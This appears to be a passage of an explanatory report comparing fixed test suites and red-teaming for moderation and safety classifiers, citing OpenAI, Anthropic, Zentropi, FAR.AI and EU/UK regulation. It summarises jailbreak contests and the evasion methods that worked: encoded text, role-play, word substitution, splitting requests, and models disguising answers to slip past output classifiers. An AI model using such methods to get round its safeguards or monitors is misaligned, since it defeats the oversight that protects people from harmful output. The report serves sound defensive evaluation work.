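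A developer who has trained on attacks needs fresh attackers to test the new version, preferably people who didn't contribute to the training data and who use different strategies. Ziegler's team assigned each contractor to a random classifier each day without revealing which one it was. This kept differences in the contractors' skill from looking like differences between classifiers.

Test suites also need to be renewed, because any public set can end up in somebody's training data. *SDEval* alters existing safety tests to produce new ones for models that handle images and text. If a developer's score falls from 95% on last year's suite to 85% on this year's, the developer may have trained on the old cases, or the new cases may be harder. Running the old version of the classifier on the new suite helps to distinguish these explanations.

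Readers can judge a score only if the developer reports what the classifier trained on. Angulo and colleagues had two reviewers examine 41 documents on AI evaluation, and none addressed all five types of contamination. The reviewers often disagreed about how to code a document, so the detailed results are rough. The proposed reporting form lets developers answer "unknown", which is often the only honest answer for those who build a classifier on another company's language model.

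## How do developers, platforms and regulators use the two methods?

Developers of moderation classifiers publish far more about fixed tests than about attacks. The main exceptions are the classifiers that stop AI models from helping with weapons. Companies have paid outsiders to attack these classifiers. European and British law covers the accuracy of platforms' moderation but doesn't require platforms to use either method on a classifier.

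### OpenAI's pipeline in 2022

The best-documented early case is the moderation classifier OpenAI ran in 2022. Harmful prompts were so rare that labelling random traffic did little to improve the classifier. OpenAI therefore labelled a mix of random texts, texts the current classifier scored highly, and texts with scores close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In an experiment by Markov and colleagues, about 40% of the texts selected this way were harmful in some respect, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the selected texts, compared with 0.03% of the random sample.

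OpenAI then checked the trained classifier in two ways that went beyond an ordinary test set. The first used the word-deleting software that exposed the "all immigrants" fault. Markov and colleagues checked the remaining words against keyword lists and the verdicts of other companies' services. About 3% of the shortened texts didn't look unsafe, and these revealed several other faults. Full stops raised some scores. Some texts hardly shrank, which suggested that the classifier had memorised them. A sexist insult with spaces between its letters shrank to its last two letters, so the classifier wasn't reading it as a word.

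As a second check, OpenAI's own staff red-teamed the classifier before each release. They found that the "#" symbol raised hate scores and that the classifier confused dislike of black cats with hatred of black people. Both faults cause false positives, which red-teamers often neglect. To fix them, the team added synthetic examples and changed the mix of training texts. The team had to use synthetic examples carefully, because the classifier got worse when they added machine-written texts with unchecked labels in a set twice the size of the existing training data.

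Markov and colleagues list the faults but do not report how many people searched for them, for how long, or how often they succeeded, so a later team could not tell whether a new version was harder to fool. They concluded that internally red-teaming every version was "not a scalable approach" and planned an interface to make the red-teamers more efficient. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not yet rigorously tested the classifier in those languages.

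### What developers report now

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models that label text according to whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the release a preview intended to gather feedback, and says ROOST, an organisation for open-source online safety tools, helped test it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports mostly fixed tests. In the hardest one, a model read several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2% and GPT-5 43.2%. This all-or-nothing scoring gives lower figures than accuracy on a single policy would. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent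 errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so we can't calculate the accuracy on a single one.

OpenAI also used the test set it had published with its 2022 classifier. All six models compared had F1 scores between 78.7% and 82.9%, so the set no longer separates them well.

The evaluation includes known jailbreaks only in conversations where the safeguard model acts as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against. OpenAI considers resistance to jailbreaks less important for these models because they are meant for internal use. This is reasonable for attacks by people chatting with the model, but the people who write the posts it judges may also want to fool it, and OpenAI reports no test of that.

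In a chat test, the smaller safeguard model resisted 51.2% of user attempts to override the operator's instructions, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. This gives some cause for concern because a post could also contain an instruction addressed to the classifier, though a chat test doesn't measure how often that would work.

Zentropi, a company that sells moderation tools, released a similar model in 2025. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) tests the model on seven kinds of harm and reports precision and recall separately for five of them, which shows over-blocking as well as misses. Precision was 89% and recall 93% on Zentropi's own hate speech test, compared with 69% and 78% on harassment. The tests cover only American English and include no adversarial attacks.

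CoPE's tests keep the text fixed and change the policy, for instance by removing one group from the list of protected groups, whereas ordinary contrast cases change a few words of the text. The same text can therefore violate one policy and be permitted under another, so a model that ignores the policy and flags whatever looks hateful will fail one of the two versions. Changing the policy in this way would be useful in other suites. Chakrabarti and colleagues also held back some of the policies and some of the texts from training.

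Anthropic has published much more about attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its AI models.

| Classifier | Fixed tests | Attacks on the classifier | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation classifier, 2022 | Average precision on several datasets | Internal red-teaming, with faults listed but no success rate | Examples only |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 2025 | Accuracy under several policies, F1 | None reported | No separate figure |
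| CoPE, 2025 | Precision, recall and F1 | None reported | Precision |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks | Hours, participants and successes | Refusals on real traffic |

The difference partly reflects what each classifier is for. A missed insult does limited harm, and a platform can delete the post later, but nobody can take back instructions for a chemical weapon once a user has them.

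### Paying outsiders to attack

Anthropic ran two contests on the first generation of the guard that Cunningham and colleagues later rebuilt. Participants in both tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. The first contest offered up to $15,000 to invited participants, who attacked a prototype for two months. The second was a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes later attacks on the second generation by Anthropic and others.

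| | Invited contest | Public demonstration | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 | Not stated |
| Hours of attack | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 | Over 1,700 |
| Attempts | Not stated | Over 300,000 chats | 198,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other findings | Too many harmless queries refused | Three more people answered all eight questions | One high-risk vulnerability |

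The prototype had a clean record, but it refused too many harmless queries and needed a lot of computation to run. Anthropic reduced both problems before the public demonstration. The improved version let through 4.4% of Anthropic's 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, compared with 86% for the AI model without classifiers. Despite this strong result on a fixed test, people still found a universal jailbreak.

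Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days of Anthropic's demonstration, but four people did in the last two. If Anthropic had ended it after five days, it would have reported no successes against the same classifier. The successful methods included encoded text, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone who wanted to build a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

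Further attacks led Anthropic to redesign the system. Some attackers split a harmful request into parts that each looked harmless. Others got the AI model to disguise its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer did not flag it. Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that checks the whole exchange. This cut successful attacks by human red-teamers by more than half but needed 50% more computation. Adding the lightweight first stage reduced the final system's extra computation to about 1% of what the AI model uses.

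The single high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts gives a rate of 0.005 per thousand. An attacker wouldn't necessarily need 198,000 tries, since many attempts were probably variations on methods that had already failed. The number of hours is a better but still rough guide. If discoveries occur at random over time, one discovery in 1,700 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about one every 300 hours.

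Anthropic has since made the contest permanent. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants get free access to a copy of its latest model with the current classifiers, and can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful questions about biology. The programme also tests whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks.

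According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026), OpenAI's public programme covers risks such as hijacked agents but excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional private campaigns on particular harms. It also excludes ways around the content policy that have no safety or abuse impact, so someone who found a way to get ordinary insults past OpenAI's moderation service would probably earn nothing. These programmes therefore provide little information about hate speech classifiers.

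Independent organisations also run attacks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports a test of four AI models by FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The group combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biological weapons.

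| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided search | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expert guidance found far more jailbreaks than random search with half as many attacks, so a low success rate from random search alone would have been misleading. The results cover whole systems, including each model's own training to refuse, so they can't show how much the classifiers contributed. The attacks also came from a known list, so the two zeros, like a perfect score on a functional test, rule out many known weaknesses but provide less evidence about new ones. FAR.AI treats its accompanying standard as a minimum, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes it as consisting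 entirely of defences that other developers already use.

### When the classifier belongs to someone else

Many platforms use a classifier run by another company and can't control when it changes. Perspective API, which features in much of the research on both methods, is still running as of October 2026. According to its closure notice, however, Jigsaw stopped handling new requests for access in February and won't help users move to another service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

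The closure affects research as well as moderation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from it for researchers who use such services as measurement tools. After December, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score by running the same texts again. A platform that saved its functional tests can run them on a replacement to see which abilities it would gain or lose. Old attacks may not work equally well on the replacement, so the platform also needs new red-teaming.

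### A working cycle

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) combines fixed tests and red-teaming in a routine for AI assistants in fields such as healthcare. The routine draws on earlier research and on experience with one assistant in clinical research software, but Zhou did not run an experiment comparing teams that follow it with teams that don't. Still, most of it transfers easily to moderation, and it addresses several problems found in research on classifiers.

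**Functional tests should run after every change.** Zhou recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change. For a moderation classifier, the relevant changes include new training data, a new threshold and an upgrade by an outside provider. The team should decide beforehand which results would block a release, because people are tempted to explain away a bad score when the new version is otherwise ready. Each hateful test case needs a related harmless one, so that a classifier can't pass by flagging more of everything.

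Developers and platforms should red-team a classifier before a release and after a change of policy. If a platform extends its hate speech rules to cover vulnerable workers, for example, some cases in its test suite will need new labels, and attackers can look for insults that fall just outside the new wording. The red team should include people who didn't work on the training data, and it should record its hours, attempts and successes so that the next team can compare results.

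**Developers can turn each confirmed failure into a family of tests.** Zhou divides red-teaming into exploration, in which testers search for failures, and consolidation, in which they turn selected failures into repeatable cases. Suppose a red team discovers that a classifier misses discrimination phrased as a housing advertisement, such as "Room to let, no [IDENTITY]". First, people who didn't write the attack confirm that it breaks the policy. The team then writes versions with different groups, goods and phrasings, and adds harmless contrast cases such as "Room to let, no smokers" and a complaint about landlords who used to exclude the group. Without the contrast cases, the repaired classifier might flag every advertisement that contains "no".

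The team should train on only part of the family and keep the rest for testing. Ideally, the test portion contains phrasings that don't appear in the training portion, because classifiers trained on HateCheck did well on new versions of familiar sentences without learning much about hate.

**Monitoring live traffic.** Zhou suggests tracking user feedback, refusal rates and changes in what people ask, and rerunning selected tests on the live system. Platforms also need to look for false negatives, but a random sample is a poor way to find rare ones. In the earlier example, a classifier catches 153 of the 170 hateful threats in a million prompts, which leaves 17 among almost 990,000 unflagged prompts. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the unflagged prompts at random would have about an 84% chance of missing all 17.

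OpenAI selects some texts at random, but makes the search more efficient by also favouring texts with high or uncertain scores. A successful attacker produces threats that the classifier confidently rates as harmless, and these can appear only in the random part of the sample, where they are very rare. Monitoring therefore doesn't replace red-teaming, though user reports may reveal some of the same failures.

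### What it costs, and who reads the texts

The cost of red-teaming varies greatly with the target. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who completed its public demonstration, or about $15 per hour of all participants' time. That is close to an ordinary hourly wage for annotation, but 335 of the 339 participants received no prize. An open-ended bounty also costs the company little when nobody succeeds.

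OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its own Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the Safety Reasoner after the user has received a response. A red team should attack the whole system, because a text that gets past the smaller classifiers may never reach the Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also found that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform the safeguard models.

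Both methods require people to read or write abuse. Markov and colleagues report that counsellors vetted OpenAI's annotators and explained the risks to them before they agreed to the work. The annotators could use mental health services and stop at any time. This is the company's description of its policy, and the paper gives no figures on how many people left or how the work affected them.

Functional tests can reduce people's exposure to abusive content, since one template produces cases for many groups and nobody needs to write each one. Exposure is harder to reduce in red-teaming, because testers have to keep inventing abuse until some of it gets past the classifier.

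Software can do some of the reading. For CoPE, a language model reworded each draft policy, and a labelling system then applied both versions to the same texts. People reviewed only the texts whose two labels differed, and these differences mostly revealed unclear rules. This saved a lot of work and spared people much unpleasant reading. However, reviewers didn't see texts that got the same wrong label under both versions, so people still need to check a random sample of any test suite built this way.

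### Should anyone publish successful attacks?

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) draw on computer security to argue for openness. They cite two staff members of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, who wrote that security specialists generally think publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. Many attackers will obtain the tools anyway. François and colleagues add that open systems allow independent scrutiny, and that developers who run their own safety tools are less exposed to unexpected updates.

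That argument is about tools and applies less well to a list of inputs that beat a particular classifier. A software company can often close a security hole completely with an update, but a classifier retrained on published attacks may remain vulnerable to close variations. The disguised words that fooled Perspective in 2017 also worked in new sentences, so publishing a few of them would have helped people get many other posts past it.

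Participants in Anthropic's bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They also can't discuss the questions, the classifiers or the models. These cautious rules protect the system, but they let Anthropic decide what the public learns about the results. Other developers, whose models may have the same weakness, also have to wait for Anthropic to tell them.

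Anthropic took a reasonable middle course after the public demonstration. It published the number of participants, hours and successes and the general types of attack, but not the full prompts. Outsiders can use such figures to judge how thorough a test was, and attackers learn little from them, so there seems to be little good reason to keep them secret. Whether to publish exact inputs depends on the harm they could do. Publishing misspelt insults lets other researchers rerun the test at modest risk, but a working method for extracting weapons instructions should go to the affected companies first.

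### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's AI Act are all relevant to content moderation, but none explicitly requires functional testing or red-teaming of a moderation classifier.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it asks for | Either method for moderation classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 15 | Online intermediaries, apart from most small firms | Accuracy indicators and the possible error rate of automated moderation | No |
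| Digital Services Act, Article 42 | Very large platforms and search engines | The same indicators for each official EU language | No |
| Ofcom's illegal content codes, December 2024 | Large services and those with several kinds of risk | Targets for the speed and accuracy of moderation | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Accuracy, and resilience against attempts at evasion | No, because moderation isn't on the high-risk list |
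| AI Act, Article 55 | The most capable general-purpose AI models | Evaluation, including adversarial testing of the model | Only indirectly |

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their content moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms have to report every six months. The article doesn't define accuracy or the error rate. A platform could report precision, which ignores harmful posts the classifier misses, or an error rate over all posts, most of which are harmless. Neither would show how the classifier performs against people trying to evade it. The breakdown by language is more useful because the same model's results differ so much between languages.

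Under Articles 34 and 35, very large platforms must also assess how their moderation systems affect risks such as the spread of illegal content. They must then take measures to reduce those risks, which may include testing and adapting their algorithms. Independent auditors check compliance every year. Platforms could use functional tests and red-teaming as evidence of compliance, but the Act lets them choose their methods.

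Ofcom, the UK regulator, writes codes of practice under the Online Safety Act. A service that follows the codes counts as meeting the corresponding legal duties, though it may choose other measures. In the December 2024 codes, Ofcom asks the services in the table to set targets for how quickly and accurately they moderate. Some services must also use software that recognises known images of child abuse, configured to balance precision and recall. That software matches images against a database, so testing it gives little evidence of how well a classifier judges new text.

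The AI Act comes closest to requiring red-teaming. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computational operations, far more than a typical guard model needs. The requirement applies to the large model, so a company that sells only a small classifier does not have to comply.

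A guard model can still be scrutinized as part of the larger system. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, are expected to use safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The code lists input and output filtering as an example, so a signatory that relies on a guard model has good reason to red-team it. Social networks that use similar classifiers on their users' posts have no equivalent instruction.
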